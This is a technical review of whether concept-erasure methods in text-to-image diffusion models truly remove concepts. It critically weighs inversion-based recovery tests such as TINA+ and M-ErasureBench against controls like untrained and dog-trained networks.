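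Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, approximate likelihoods in diffusion models because they consider exact ones too computationally demanding. They add noise to a picture, have two models predict the noise, and add up the differences between the models' squared errors over many timesteps. If the approximation is off by a similar amount for both models, the one with the smaller total error assigns the picture a higher likelihood. They use this method to compare an unlearned model with one never trained on the unwanted data, but it would work equally well for comparing the likelihood of the same church pictures in an erased and an unerased model.

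In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025) trained a small model without text input on handwritten digits and one picture of a T-shirt, which made up 1% of the training data. They then tried to remove the T-shirt in several ways. For each model, they counted the T-shirts in 30,720 random samples and calculated the exact negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the T-shirt picture. Unlike the NLL of a seed, this includes the volume factor.

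| Model | Share of T-shirts | NLL of the T-shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74% | 1.00 |
| Retrained from scratch without the T-shirt | 0% | 6.17 |
| Fine-tuned on the digits alone | 0.04% | 1.19 |
| Their method, SISS, at its gentlest setting | 0.003% | 1.04 |
| SISS, balanced setting | 0% | 8.09 |

The balanced setting of SISS combines training on the digits with pushing the model away from the T-shirt. It removed the T-shirt from the samples with little loss of quality (the Inception Score fell from 9.6 to 9.2). It also raised the T-shirt's NLL above its value under the model that had never seen a T-shirt.

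The two measures can change by very different amounts. The gentlest setting cut the share of T-shirts about 250-fold, while the NLL rose by only 0.04. Alberti and colleagues do not state the NLL's unit. If it is per pixel, as is common, a rise of 0.04 over 784 pixels adds up to about 31 units, a very large fall in density. In either case, the share of samples is easier to interpret, but the NLL can distinguish models whose shares are too small to measure by counting samples.

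### Is full erasure intractable?

Rusanovsky and colleagues ask whether erasing an image would require making all the seeds they can find for it lead to other pictures, and whether doing so would be enough. If erasure means that no seed produces the image, it cannot succeed, at least in an idealised sampler, because when an eraser gives one seed a new picture, some other seed produces the old one. This happens whatever the network has learned, so it does not show that knowledge is hard to remove.

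If erasure means bringing the probability mass close to zero, the number of seeds does not prevent it. Even the interval from 1.100 to 1.101 contains infinitely many seeds, but it holds very little probability. An eraser does not have to handle seeds one at a time, because changing the weights moves the boundaries of whole regions at once. Alberti and colleagues reduced the share of T-shirts in their samples to zero without searching for individual seeds. In another small example, *Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) suppresses one of the three peaks of a simple distribution by limiting its likelihood. For the same degree of suppression, this disturbed the other two peaks less than ESD's target did.

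Neither example proves that the same is possible for churches in Stable Diffusion. One T-shirt among digits is easy to separate, while churches share walls, windows and towers with many buildings that the model should still be able to draw. Removing nearly all the probability mass of churches may therefore degrade images of other buildings too much for full erasure to be practical. To find out, one would have to measure how often the model draws churches under several prompts, including the empty one, and how well it draws other buildings as erasure gets stronger.

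## How much of the picture is already in the seed?

When an erased model redraws a church from an inverted seed, the recovery rate does not measure how much of the church came from the weights and how much from the seed. At one extreme, the seed contains the whole picture. The toy network used earlier to explain inversion turns any image latent into a copy of itself at about 0.45 times the size, and the sampler only has to scale the copy back up. Ordinary generation is the other extreme, because its seed is random noise that was not derived from a picture. That seed determines which of the network's possible pictures is drawn, but whatever makes the result look like a church comes from the weights and the prompt.

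Inverted seeds fall somewhere in between. With an empty prompt, the image depends more on the seed, which then has to determine the concept as well as the layout.

### Running a seed on a different network

One way to separate the seed's contribution from the network's is to make the seed on one network and run it on another. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) did this in *M-ErasureBench* with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and three erasers: ESD, UCE and Receler. The concepts were the ten CIFAR-10 classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. For each class, the unerased model generated 150 images from five prompt templates and 30 random seeds.

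They used plain DDIM inversion to turn each picture into a seed, running it on the erased model in one setting and on the unerased model in the other. In both settings, the erased model then generated a picture from the seed. They checked this picture for the concept with GroundingDINO, which detects objects named in a text. They repeated the test with four prompts, ranging from no text to the concept's name.

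| Prompt | ESD, own seeds | ESD, borrowed | UCE, own seeds | UCE, borrowed | Receler, own seeds | Receler, borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92.9% | 57.3% | 94.9% | 95.2% | 94.4% | 79.0% |
| "image" | 70.7% | 40.7% | 74.7% | 58.9% | 77.3% | 44.8% |
| "object" | 55.7% | 53.1% | 47.9% | 36.9% | 56.9% | 54.4% |
| Concept's name | 57.5% | 39.5% | 91.2% | 34.7% | 59.7% | 28.0% |

With random seeds and ordinary prompts naming the concept, the same erased models produced it in 26.5% (ESD), 18.5% (UCE) and 15.0% (Receler) of pictures, compared with 96.1% for the unerased model. All the inverted seeds in the table gave higher rates than the erased models did with random seeds, including borrowed seeds prompted with the word the eraser targeted.

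The differences between prompts are probably due more to guidance than to erasure. With the models' own seeds, recovery falls steeply under "image" and "object", although neither word names the erased concept. Weng and colleagues used a guidance scale of 7.5, which has no effect when the prompt is empty but magnifies inversion errors when there is any text. UCE's 91.2% recovery under the concept's name fits this explanation if the edit makes the model's output for the name nearly the same as for empty text, because guidance would then have almost nothing to magnify.

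### What a borrowed seed can show

In an idealised sampler, every network has a seed for every picture, whatever it has learned. But a seed made on one network isn't guaranteed to produce the same picture on another, so success with a borrowed seed is better evidence than success with a network's own seed. It shows that the erased model still follows roughly the same route from noise to picture as the unerased model. For Receler, the 79.0% with borrowed seeds is therefore more informative than the 94.4% with its own.

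The result for UCE was almost entirely predictable from the formula for the edit. UCE changes only how the cross-attention layers respond to text, so under an empty prompt the edited model should behave almost exactly like the original. The rates for single classes are consistent with this: own and borrowed seeds give identical rates for five of the ten classes, and the other five differ by no more than two pictures out of 150. The 95.2% confirms that UCE left the model's ability to draw these objects intact.

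Successful transfer does not show where the concept came from. Weng and colleagues made the transferred seed by inverting a picture of an airplane, so any trace of the airplane in the seed goes with it to the second network. Networks that have learned the same distribution of pictures should also share seeds. Staniszewski and colleagues review work in which models trained on different parts of a dataset, or with different architectures, learned nearly the same mapping from noise to images. Agreement between an edited model and its parent is unsurprising if the edit is small.

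Failed transfer is also easy to over-interpret. With borrowed seeds, the ESD models generated a deer in 34.0% of cases and a truck in 30.0%, compared with 94.7% and 90.7% with their own seeds. ESD evidently changed which seeds lead to these objects. It may also have changed which seeds lead to everything else, since a small change in the network's predictions adds up over 50 steps. One could test this by running borrowed seeds for cats on a model with airplanes erased. If the cats disappeared about as often as the airplanes, the loss would be a side effect of changing the weights and have little to do with the erased concept.

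Weng and colleagues also used seeds from Stable Diffusion v1.5, which is closely related to v1.4 but has different weights. With an empty prompt, recovery was 89.9% for ESD, 90.5% for Receler and 78.1% for UCE, down from 95.2% for UCE with v1.4 seeds. They nevertheless describe the rates as consistently higher than with v1.4 seeds, and suggest that the mismatch puts the seeds outside the regions where the eraser learned to suppress the concept. If UCE behaves like the unerased v1.4 here, the unerased model should also score about 78%, and ESD's edit would somehow have made the model better at using another model's seeds. Running the test on unerased v1.4 would show whether this is a real effect or a difference in the set-up.

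### Fresh noise over the object

Another experiment in *M-ErasureBench* destroys part of the latent and leaves the weights alone. Weng and colleagues designed it as a defence, called IRECE, which works while the model is generating:

1. The erased model starts from the inverted seed and denoises it as usual until timestep 781 of 1,000, about a fifth of the way through.
2. Cross-attention maps for the concept's name show which parts of the latent the network associates with that word. The method adds the maps from all layers and keeps the positions above a threshold.
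3. Fresh random noise replaces the latent at those positions, and denoising continues.

At timestep 781 of Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the image latent has a weight of about 0.21 and the noise has a weight of about 0.98. Fresh noise therefore has nearly the right scale, and the sampler can continue denoising from it.

With the models' own seeds and an empty prompt, recovery dropped from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.5% for UCE. In the example pictures, airplanes, birds, deer, ships and trucks mostly vanished, while something else replaced automobiles, cats, dogs, frogs and horses. The surroundings stayed largely the same.

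The weights were the same before and after the masking, so the drop must come from the latent. The information that led the model to draw an airplane in that spot was already in that part of the latent when the picture was still mostly noise. But the drop doesn't show that the weights have lost the concept. An unerased model would also lose the airplane if someone replaced that part of the latent and gave it no prompt, because nothing would steer it toward drawing another one. The UCE models are close to unerased, and their rate fell by 40 points.

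The recoveries that remain after masking are more informative about what the weights contain. Where the mask covers the whole object, a new automobile can only come from the network, with a road or street around the gap as a cue. The UCE models still produced an automobile in 82.0% of masked pictures and the ESD models in 62.7%. Over all ten classes the rates are 54.5% and 35.1%, which suggests that ESD makes a model somewhat less likely to draw the concept even without text.

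That comparison has a weakness because, with own seeds, IRECE takes the attention maps from the erased model. An eraser that changes the response to the word "truck" may also move the mask, and a mask that misses part of the truck would leave information behind. With borrowed seeds, the maps come from the unerased model for every eraser, and UCE still keeps more of the concepts than ESD (54.7% against 29.0%), but many of the ESD pictures had lost the object before the masking began. Applying the same masks to the erased and unerased models would make the comparison fair. Masks of the same size placed elsewhere in the picture would show how much damage any patch of noise does.

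The experiment also doesn't test the seed itself, because by timestep 781 the network has already worked on the latent for ten steps. Weng and colleagues found that intervening earlier disrupted the structure of the whole picture, so the information may be less confined to one region in the seed than it is a few steps later.

### What the plots of seeds leave open

In the t-SNE plots by Xiang and colleagues, the seeds lie mixed together, while the features inside the U-Net cluster by concept. The features may cluster only because each concept had its own erased network. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the seeds are "indistinguishable from random noise" and that the concept must come from knowledge stored in the network. In their later paper on TINA+, they repeat the plots with the same design but say only that the result is "consistent with" the activation of leftover representations.

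The lack of visible structure in the plot of seeds is weak evidence too. t-SNE works from the distances between points, and in 16,384 dimensions these can hide a pattern that many seeds share. Suppose all church seeds share a pattern that makes up 1% of their squared length. Two church seeds would then lie about 180.1 apart on average, and a church seed and a tench seed about 181.0. Distances between random seeds vary by about 1, so the difference would hardly show in the plot. But if the pattern were known, measuring how strongly each seed contains it would separate the church seeds from the others by about 13 standard deviations.

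The plot also groups the seeds by concept, but the question is how much each seed contains of its own picture. Two seeds could each contain a faint copy of a different church, one with the tower on the left and the other with it on the right. Compared position by position, these copies would be little more alike than a church and a garbage truck. Making the same plot from the image latents, which certainly contain the pictures, would be a simple check. If those also fail to separate by concept, the plot of seeds could not have shown whether the seeds contain their pictures.

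Staniszewski and colleagues tested whether an inverted seed can be matched to its own picture. They generated 2,000 images, inverted them, and matched each seed to the image nearest to it in plain distance. For two models that work on image latents, as Stable Diffusion does, this picked the right image for 100% and 91% of the seeds at 100 sampling steps. Random guessing would be right one time in 2,000. So inverted seeds can look like noise and still be recognisably related to their pictures.

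The same test worked equally well on the random noise from which the models had originally generated the images, although no picture had been encoded in that noise. The resemblance presumably arises because sampling leaves part of the noise pattern in the finished latent. A measurable link between seed and picture is therefore normal and does not prove that inversion encoded the picture in the seed. Proving that requires finding structure that inverted seeds have and random noise lacks.

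### Traces of the picture in inverted seeds

Staniszewski and colleagues found that the noise in inverted seeds is flatter in plain areas of the image, such as sky, sea, smooth surfaces and empty backgrounds. For a church under a clear sky, this would leave a silhouette in the seed, with normal noise where the building stands and flatter noise around it.

The researchers traced the problem to the start of inversion, when the network has to predict the noise in a latent that contains almost none. Its predictions are too uniform in plain areas. For one of the latent-space models, the first five of 50 steps produced 60% of the total error in plain areas and 45% of the error elsewhere.

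These traces affect what a model draws. Staniszewski and colleagues generated pictures with a new prompt, starting from either seeds inverted from an earlier picture or the original random noise. In DeepFloyd IF, which works directly on pixels, pictures from the inverted seeds matched the old prompt better than those from the original noise (a similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.27) and the new prompt slightly worse. The inverted seeds had kept some of the old picture's content. The effect was smaller in SDXL (0.35 compared with 0.32), which is more closely related to Stable Diffusion v1.4, so it is unlikely to explain why whole churches reappear.

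More accurate inversion does not remove the traces. Zeng and colleagues found a visible outline around the head in face seeds from ReNoise and from AIDI, another method based on repeated substitution, and similar artefacts in seeds for bedrooms and churches. For churches, ReNoise cut the reconstruction error of plain DDIM inversion by about 99%, but the seed error only by about half. On SDXL, Staniszewski and colleagues measured correlations between neighbouring positions of 0.13 to 0.14 for ReNoise, compared with 0.16 for plain inversion and 0.08 for true noise. Rusanovsky and colleagues used more refinements per step than either of those ReNoise runs, so their seeds may be cleaner, but they are probably not free of traces.

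Even a seed without numerical errors would retain some of the picture because of how developers train these models. Lin, Liu and colleagues point out in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (2023) that the usual noise schedules, including Stable Diffusion's, never reach pure noise. According to *One More Step* (2023), the image still has a weight of 0.068 at the last timestep.

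That is visible only in an average. One channel of the latent has 4,096 numbers, and the average of that many random draws varies by only about 0.016. If the channel averages 1 in an image latent, the image shifts the seed's average by 0.068, more than four times as much. *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023) explains that a model can therefore learn to keep coarse features, such as this average, unchanged as it removes the noise. This is why Stable Diffusion tends to produce pictures of medium brightness from random seeds, so a correct seed for a very dark or very bright picture should have a shifted average.

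The traces from the early steps are easy to remove. Staniszewski and colleagues skipped the first two of 50 inversion steps and mixed the picture with random noise instead, as in training. In one latent-space model, this lowered the correlation between neighbouring positions from 0.16 to 0.04, the level of true noise, while the average reconstruction error rose only from 0.05 to 0.07. TINA+ does the same with the first 10% of its steps and still recovered churches in 89.5% of cases on average across eight models from which the concept had been erased, so the recoveries do not depend on the flattened patches of sky.

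A seed that looks like noise can still hold information about a picture, though, since these seeds rebuild particular pictures, and Xiang and colleagues found that even an untrained network can sometimes do so from its own seeds. A stricter experiment would combine the two precautions by making the seeds on the unerased model, replacing the first steps with random noise, confirming that the seeds look like noise, and then running them on the erased model with an empty prompt. If churches came back, the erased model's weights would be the likely source, because the seeds would have no visible trace of the image and would not have been fitted to that model.

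## Could a network that never learned the concept pass the same test?

Yes. In August 2026, Xiang and colleagues ran inversion on an untrained U-Net with random weights. When they used TINA, classifiers found Van Gogh's style in 60% of the pictures the network rebuilt and Taylor Swift's face in 88%. They then added two constraints to prevent this and named the new method TINA+. Under both constraints, the untrained network never passes the test, while erased models still rebuild most pictures of the erased concept.

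### The untrained network's scores

Xiang and colleagues used 50 pictures of each concept. For each picture, they used the untrained network with an empty prompt to search for a seed, ran the same network forwards from that seed, and gave the result to a classifier. Every recovery is a false positive, because the network's random weights contain no information about painters or singers.

| Method | Van Gogh | Taylor Swift |
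|---|---|---|
| Plain DDIM inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with a noised starting point | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ (noised starting point and energy penalty) | 0% | 0% |

More accurate inversion made the problem worse. TINA had more false positives than plain inversion, and its pictures were closer to the originals on all three similarity measures in the paper. TINA's lead over plain inversion on erased models therefore doesn't show that it finds more knowledge.

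In the first TINA paper, an ESD model with Van Gogh erased had a recovery rate of 70% (35 of 50 pictures). The untrained network's rate was 60% (30 of 50). Two equally capable networks would differ by at least that much by chance about three times in ten. The STEREO model's rate was 44%, lower than the untrained network's. Xiang and colleagues had called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof that the visual knowledge persists", and had taken the 44% as a sign that much of Van Gogh's style survived STEREO. Neither conclusion follows if a network without any knowledge scores 60%. The TINA+ paper uses "stronger evidence" instead of "definitive proof".

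The same problem affects other work. *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?* (2025) states the reasoning behind such tests: if a model still reconstructs an unacceptable picture, the weights that generate such pictures must still be there. The untrained network is a counterexample to this reasoning. Weng and colleagues used plain DDIM inversion for their recovery rates of over 92%, so those rates need the same control, although their results with borrowed seeds are less vulnerable to this problem.

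### How an untrained network copies a picture

The simplest case is a network that always predicts zero noise. The inversion step from the earlier section then reduces to $z_t = C_1 z_{t-1}$, so each step only shrinks the latent. The seed is a miniature of the image latent:

$$z_T=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\;z_0$$

In Stable Diffusion, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$ is about 0.068. Sampling divides by the same factors that inversion multiplied by, so it returns any original picture exactly. The fixed-point loss is zero at every level, so this seed would satisfy TINA's criterion perfectly.

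The scaled-down copy of the image latent is far too short to pass as noise. If the image latent has a squared length of 12,000, the seed's squared length is about 55 and its length about 7.4, whereas random seeds have a length of about 128. A randomly initialised U-Net does not predict exactly zero, but Xiang and colleagues measured the same kind of collapse in the latent's squared length $\|z_t\|^2$, which they call its energy. During inversion, the energy rose on Stable Diffusion v1.4, roughly as expected from the noise schedule, but fell on the untrained network.

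### What energy should a latent have?

In training, a noisy latent is a mixture of an image latent, with weight $a=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and random noise $\epsilon$, with weight $b=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Squaring its length gives three terms:

$$\|z_t\|^2=a^2\|z_0\|^2+2ab\,z_0^\top\epsilon+b^2\|\epsilon\|^2$$

For a given picture, the first term is fixed. The middle term averages zero, because each number in $\epsilon$ is as likely to be positive as negative. The average of $\|\epsilon\|^2$ is $D$, the number of values in the latent, which is 16,384 here. The expected energy is therefore

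$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

The variance comes from the two terms that contain noise. The product $z_0^\top\epsilon$ has variance $\|z_0\|^2$ and $\|\epsilon\|^2$ has variance $2D$. The two are uncorrelated, because reversing the sign of $\epsilon$ reverses the product and leaves the squared length unchanged. The variances therefore add up:

$$v_t=4\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\|z_0\|^2+2(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2D$$

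Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives a score that can be compared across noise levels:

$$r_t=\frac{\|z_t\|^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

TINA+ adds a penalty to the fixed-point loss when this score falls below $-\tau$, with $\tau=10$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{eng}}=\max(0,\,-r_t-10)^2$$

For the latent with energy 12,000, at the level where $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, the expected energy is 14,192 and the standard deviation is about 142. The network that predicts zero would give an energy of 6,000, nearly 58 standard deviations too low, and a penalty of about 2,270.

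At the last step, $\bar\alpha_T$ is nearly zero, so the expected energy is 16,384 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2D}\approx181$. An energy ten standard deviations below the expected value is 14,574, which corresponds to a length of about 120.7, compared with the usual 128. This limit excludes a collapsed latent, but it is generous because it allows seeds so short that random sampling would practically never produce them.

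The penalty applies only to latents with too little energy. Xiang and colleagues chose this because the untrained network failed by producing such latents, and they did not want to disturb inversions that differ slightly from the average. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the penalty stayed inactive in the part of the inversion they plotted.

They also considered checking each seed's energy after the search and rejecting bad seeds, but decided against it because the search would still produce a recognisable picture from a network that never learned the concept. However, rejecting seeds afterwards would be easier to interpret as a test of knowledge. When the penalty is part of the search, a failure may mean that the exact seed has too little energy, or only that the optimiser could not satisfy both losses.

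The optimiser has little room to do so. It can move each number by only about 0.025 per noise level, which lengthens the latent by at most 3.2, but the last inversion steps on the zero-predicting network would each shrink a latent of normal length by about 14. On such a network, the penalty probably works mostly by pushing the latent off the path that sampling would retrace, which ruins the copy without restoring normal energy. Xiang and colleagues themselves write that the penalty mitigates the collapse.

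### The noised starting point

The second change in TINA+ concerns the first steps of inversion, where the latent contains almost no noise and the energy score is too sensitive. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.999$, a limit of ten standard deviations allows the example latent to lose only 0.6% of its energy, compared with 11% at the last step. These early steps also change the latent very little, so they provide little information about the network.

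TINA+ therefore skips the first five of the 50 inversion steps. It mixes the image latent with random noise in the proportions used in training for the noise level those steps would have reached, and starts inverting from the mixture. In Stable Diffusion's schedule, $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.9 at that level, so the noise has a weight of about 0.32.

This also makes the test harder to pass by copying. Inversion and sampling can carry the noised latent to the seed and back, but the network then has to remove the added noise. A network that only rescales its input returns a noisy picture, which is probably why the noised start alone reduced the untrained network's recovery rate from 60% to 28% for Van Gogh and from 88% to 60% for Taylor Swift. Many of the degraded pictures were still recognisable, and only the energy penalty brought both rates to zero.

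### What erased models do under the constraints

The constraints make little difference to erased models. The table compares TINA+ with UnlearnDiffAtk, which has the highest average of the five prompt attacks for every concept.

| Concept | TINA+, average of eight models | TINA+, range | UnlearnDiffAtk, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 91.7% | 74–100% | 57.5% |
| Van Gogh | 66.8% | 46–74% | 46.9% |
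| Church | 89.5% | 78–94% | 49.8% |
| Garbage truck | 79.3% | 66–90% | 39.3% |
| Parachute | 88.5% | 80–94% | 56.8% |
| Tench | 75.0% | 64–82% | 32.3% |

For Van Gogh, the original TINA averaged 69.5% on the same eight erasure methods, so the constraints lowered the average for erased models by less than three points and the result for the untrained network by 60. For nudity, the average rose from 83.4% with TINA to 91.7% with TINA+, but the published percentages correspond to 142 pictures for TINA and 118 for TINA+, and the choice of pictures may explain part of the rise.

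Xiang and colleagues also erased three celebrities, using 50 pictures of each. On ESD models, TINA+ recovered Taylor Swift in 96% of pictures, Elon Musk in 98% and Adam Lambert in 94%. On STEREO models, the rates were 94% for Swift, 46% for Musk and 64% for Lambert, while all five prompt attacks scored zero. The identity detector had recognised every original picture, so the 46% for Musk is a large loss. STEREO evidently changed how the network handles some faces even without text, although a less successful search for seeds could explain part of the loss. The erased PixArt model still passed, with a recovery rate of 84% for parachutes.

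These results rule out one explanation for the recoveries, because erased models, unlike a network with random weights, can rebuild the concept without collapsed latents. The 0% is narrow evidence, since Xiang and colleagues tested the penalty on an untrained network after designing it to stop a failure they had seen on one. They ran the control only for Van Gogh and Taylor Swift and, as in the first paper, give no recovery rate for the unerased model.

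Rusanovsky and colleagues could detect a collapsed seed without the penalty, because the earth mover's distance increases when seeds are too short or too long. The seed of length 7.4 has an NLL about 8,160 below the average for random noise. In the models with churches erased, the distance is at most 754, so the church seeds cannot have collapsed as a group. The relative distance is less reliable for this purpose, because on an untrained network the seeds of the reference photographs would collapse too, and the ratio would stay near 1.

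### A network that keeps the right energy

Normal energy does not require much knowledge. Consider a network that contains only one fact about pictures, the average squared size $s^2$ of the numbers in an image latent. Its best guess at the noise is

$$\epsilon(z_t)=\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\bar\alpha_t s^2+1-\bar\alpha_t}\;z_t$$

Solving the probability-flow equation for this network shows that inversion again only rescales the picture:

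$$z_t=\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t s^2+1-\bar\alpha_t}}{s}\;z_0$$

For a picture of average energy, $\|z_0\|^2=s^2D$, the energy of $z_t$ is exactly $m_t$. The score $r_t$ is then zero at every noise level, so the penalty never applies. Yet the network has learned nothing about churches, or even about sky and walls, and its seed is just a copy of the picture rescaled to the length of ordinary noise.

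The noised starting point would only partly catch this network, because the output would be the original picture with noise on it. The untrained U-Net with a noised start and no penalty probably produced something similar, and it still passed the test for 28% of the Van Gogh pictures and 60% of the Taylor Swift pictures. The energy penalty therefore detects one way of copying a picture. Measuring the correlations between neighbouring numbers in the seed would expose the way this network does it.

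### Churches from a model trained on dogs

An untrained network is a weak control because it has learned nothing, so it cannot remove noise even from an ordinary photograph. A model that had lost only the concept of a church could still do this. A stronger control is a model trained well on pictures that do not include the concept.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, although they were studying how to generate new kinds of images rather than erasure. They took a diffusion model trained only on dog faces and used plain DDIM inversion to reconstruct 1,000 test images from other domains. The table gives the mean absolute pixel error.

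| Pictures | Error |
|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.073 |
| Human faces | 0.073 |
| Churches | 0.074 |
| Bedrooms | 0.072 |
| Galaxies | 0.067 |
| Simulated radiation fields | 0.077 |

The dog model generates dogs from random seeds, but from inverted seeds it rebuilt churches almost as accurately as dogs, and galaxies more accurately. This is the clearest evidence that a model can accurately reconstruct an image from an inverted seed without having been trained on the concept. An erased model that rebuilds a church as accurately as the unerased model may therefore have lost the concept of a church but kept a general ability to process images.

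Seed length does not distinguish the unfamiliar pictures either. The model works directly on pixels, so its seeds have 196,608 numbers, and ordinary noise of that size has a typical length of 443. The distances and angles that Zhu and colleagues report imply an average length of about 431 for dogs and 432 for churches. Both are slightly shorter than ordinary noise, and the churches are closer to it. With dogs as the reference set, the relative distance for churches would be a little under 1, which Rusanovsky and colleagues associate with a concept the model has not forgotten. The church seeds are about 2.5% short, while TINA+ allows a shortfall of 5.7% in Stable Diffusion.

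Likelihoods can be misleading for unfamiliar data more generally. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (2023) cites several studies in which generative models assigned higher likelihoods to data from outside their training domain than to familiar data.

The seeds do contain information about the domain. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 70% of the inverted seeds and tested it on the rest. It distinguished church seeds from dog seeds with 99% accuracy and human face seeds from dog seeds with 97%. The average church seed lay 33 units from the average dog seed. One could run the same test on an erased model, using seeds for churches and other buildings, and compare the classifier's accuracy with its accuracy on the unerased model. If erasure had put churches as far outside the model's domain as they are outside the dog model's, the two sets of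 seeds might become easier to separate.

Zhu and colleagues also generated new pictures of domains the frozen models had never seen. They started from inverted seeds and moved part of the way towards random draws from a bell curve fitted to 1,000 such seeds. They then discarded the roughly 84% of candidates whose distances or angles were unusual for the domain. Without careful selection, the model tended to turn candidates into images from the model's own training domain. A rebuilt human face also looked more like a dog as they added more fresh noise during sampling. So even generating new churches from seeds near the inverted ones would not prove that a model had learned churches.

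Rusanovsky and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They define "memory" as a model's ability to generate an image with reasonable likelihood, whether that ability comes from the training pictures or from generalisation. By this definition, the dog model arguably has a memory of churches. The definition makes their claim easier to defend, but the claim no longer implies that the erased model retained anything specific it had learned about churches.

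The result from the dog model may not hold for Stable Diffusion. Zhu and colleagues worked with pixels rather than image latents, used a model without text input, and measured pixel error rather than recognition. Their model was also trained on dog faces, a much narrower range of images than Stable Diffusion saw before erasure. This last difference probably strengthens the objection, because a church is more like the buildings, skies and streets in Stable Diffusion's training images than it is like a dog's face.

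### Adding noise instead of inverting

Researchers who want to detect unfamiliar pictures often avoid inversion. Graham, Pinaya and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, add random noise to a picture at a range of levels, let the model reconstruct it, and use the reconstruction errors to decide whether the picture belongs to the training domain. The model has to supply what the noise destroyed, whereas an inverted seed still encodes the picture.

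The noise level determines whether this works. *Exploring Out-of-distribution Detection for Sparse-view Computed Tomography with Diffusion Models* (2024), a study of medical scans, notes that the starting noise level strongly affects detection and that a model can reconstruct both familiar and unfamiliar images accurately. TINA+ adds only a little noise, leaving most of the picture visible, and inverts from there. Removing so little noise requires a model that can handle photographs in general, but probably not one that has learned churches.

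### The control that is still missing

Nobody has published a test in which TINA+, or ReNoise with a likelihood check, runs on a text-to-image model trained without the target concept. A suitable model for Van Gogh already exists. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained Blank Canvas Diffusion, which has the architecture of Stable Diffusion v1.4, on 9.11 million photographs. They removed pictures if the caption mentioned art or CLIP scored the image as similar to art. One of the researchers checked a sample of 10,000 remaining pictures and found no paintings, though 71 contained other artwork, such as a sculpture or a logo. The team also trained the image encoder and decoder from scratch and used a text encoder that had never processed images.

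Ren and colleagues used Blank Canvas Diffusion as a control for a text-based test. They tried to learn a text embedding for Van Gogh's style from a set of his paintings. The embedding produced pictures in the style with Stable Diffusion v1.4 but not with Blank Canvas Diffusion, so at least in the examples they show, the test can distinguish a model that has learned the style from one that has not. They did not invert the paintings into seeds to see whether Blank Canvas Diffusion could rebuild them.

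That experiment would need 50 Van Gogh pictures and three models: Stable Diffusion v1.4, an erased copy, and Blank Canvas Diffusion. If Blank Canvas Diffusion rebuilt the brushwork about as often as the erased copy, the 66.8% average for erased models would be no evidence that they had kept Van Gogh's style. If it failed where the other two succeeded, the case for retained knowledge would be much stronger. An encoder and decoder trained on photographs may blur thick paint regardless of what the U-Net does, so each picture would also need to be encoded and decoded without any diffusion steps to measure that loss.

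The original PixArt could serve as a control for tench, since it cannot draw the fish when prompted. Running TINA+ on it with the tench pictures would show how often a capable model passes the test for a concept it cannot draw. A low recovery rate would show that a well-trained network can fail the test. A high rate would not by itself show that a network can pass without having learned the concept, since PixArt may have seen the fish without learning its name.

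Inverting the T-shirt on the original, edited and retrained digit models of Alberti and colleagues would be a smaller control that needs even less compute, and it would test the method in a case where the right answer is certain.

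## Do other tests of erased models agree?

Other tests agree in part. They also bring erased concepts back, but they distinguish between erasure methods much more clearly than inversion does. One reason is that inversion gives the erased model a seed made from a complete image of the concept, while most other tests give it less information about the concept.

| Test | What the tester gives the erased model | Made anew for each picture? |
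|---|---|---|
| Inversion | A seed computed from a whole picture | Yes |
| Inpainting | A picture with the middle masked out | Yes |
| Completion | A latent that the unerased model has worked on for 5 or 10 of 50 steps | Yes |
| Relearning | A few training pictures, or noise predictions to imitate | No |
| Textual inversion | A text embedding learned from pictures of the concept | No |
| Classifier guidance | A push at each step from a classifier that recognises the concept | Yes |
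| Sparse-autoencoder audit | Fixed directions taken from the unerased model's inner activations | No |
| Noise probe | The concept's name and extra noise | No |

### Two accounts of erasure

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, propose two accounts of what an eraser does. It may interfere with the guidance that steers the model towards a concept, or it may lower the concept's unconditional likelihood, possibly to the point of removing it. Bayes' rule shows the difference:

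$$p(x\,|\,c)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(c\,|\,x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of an image without text, and $p(c\,|\,x)$ is how strongly the model connects that image with the prompt. Interfering with guidance changes only $p(c\,|\,x)$, so the model generates churches as often as before when the prompt is empty. Under the other account, erasure lowers $p(x)$ itself for churches.

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three painting styles. Two of the methods, gradient ascent (GA) and Task Vector, are blunter than those described so far. GA trains the model to make images of the concept less likely. Task Vector fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the erased concept. The last column instead gives the accuracy for unrelated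 concepts.

| Method | Concept's name | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Noise probe | Completion from step 5 | Completion from step 10 | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
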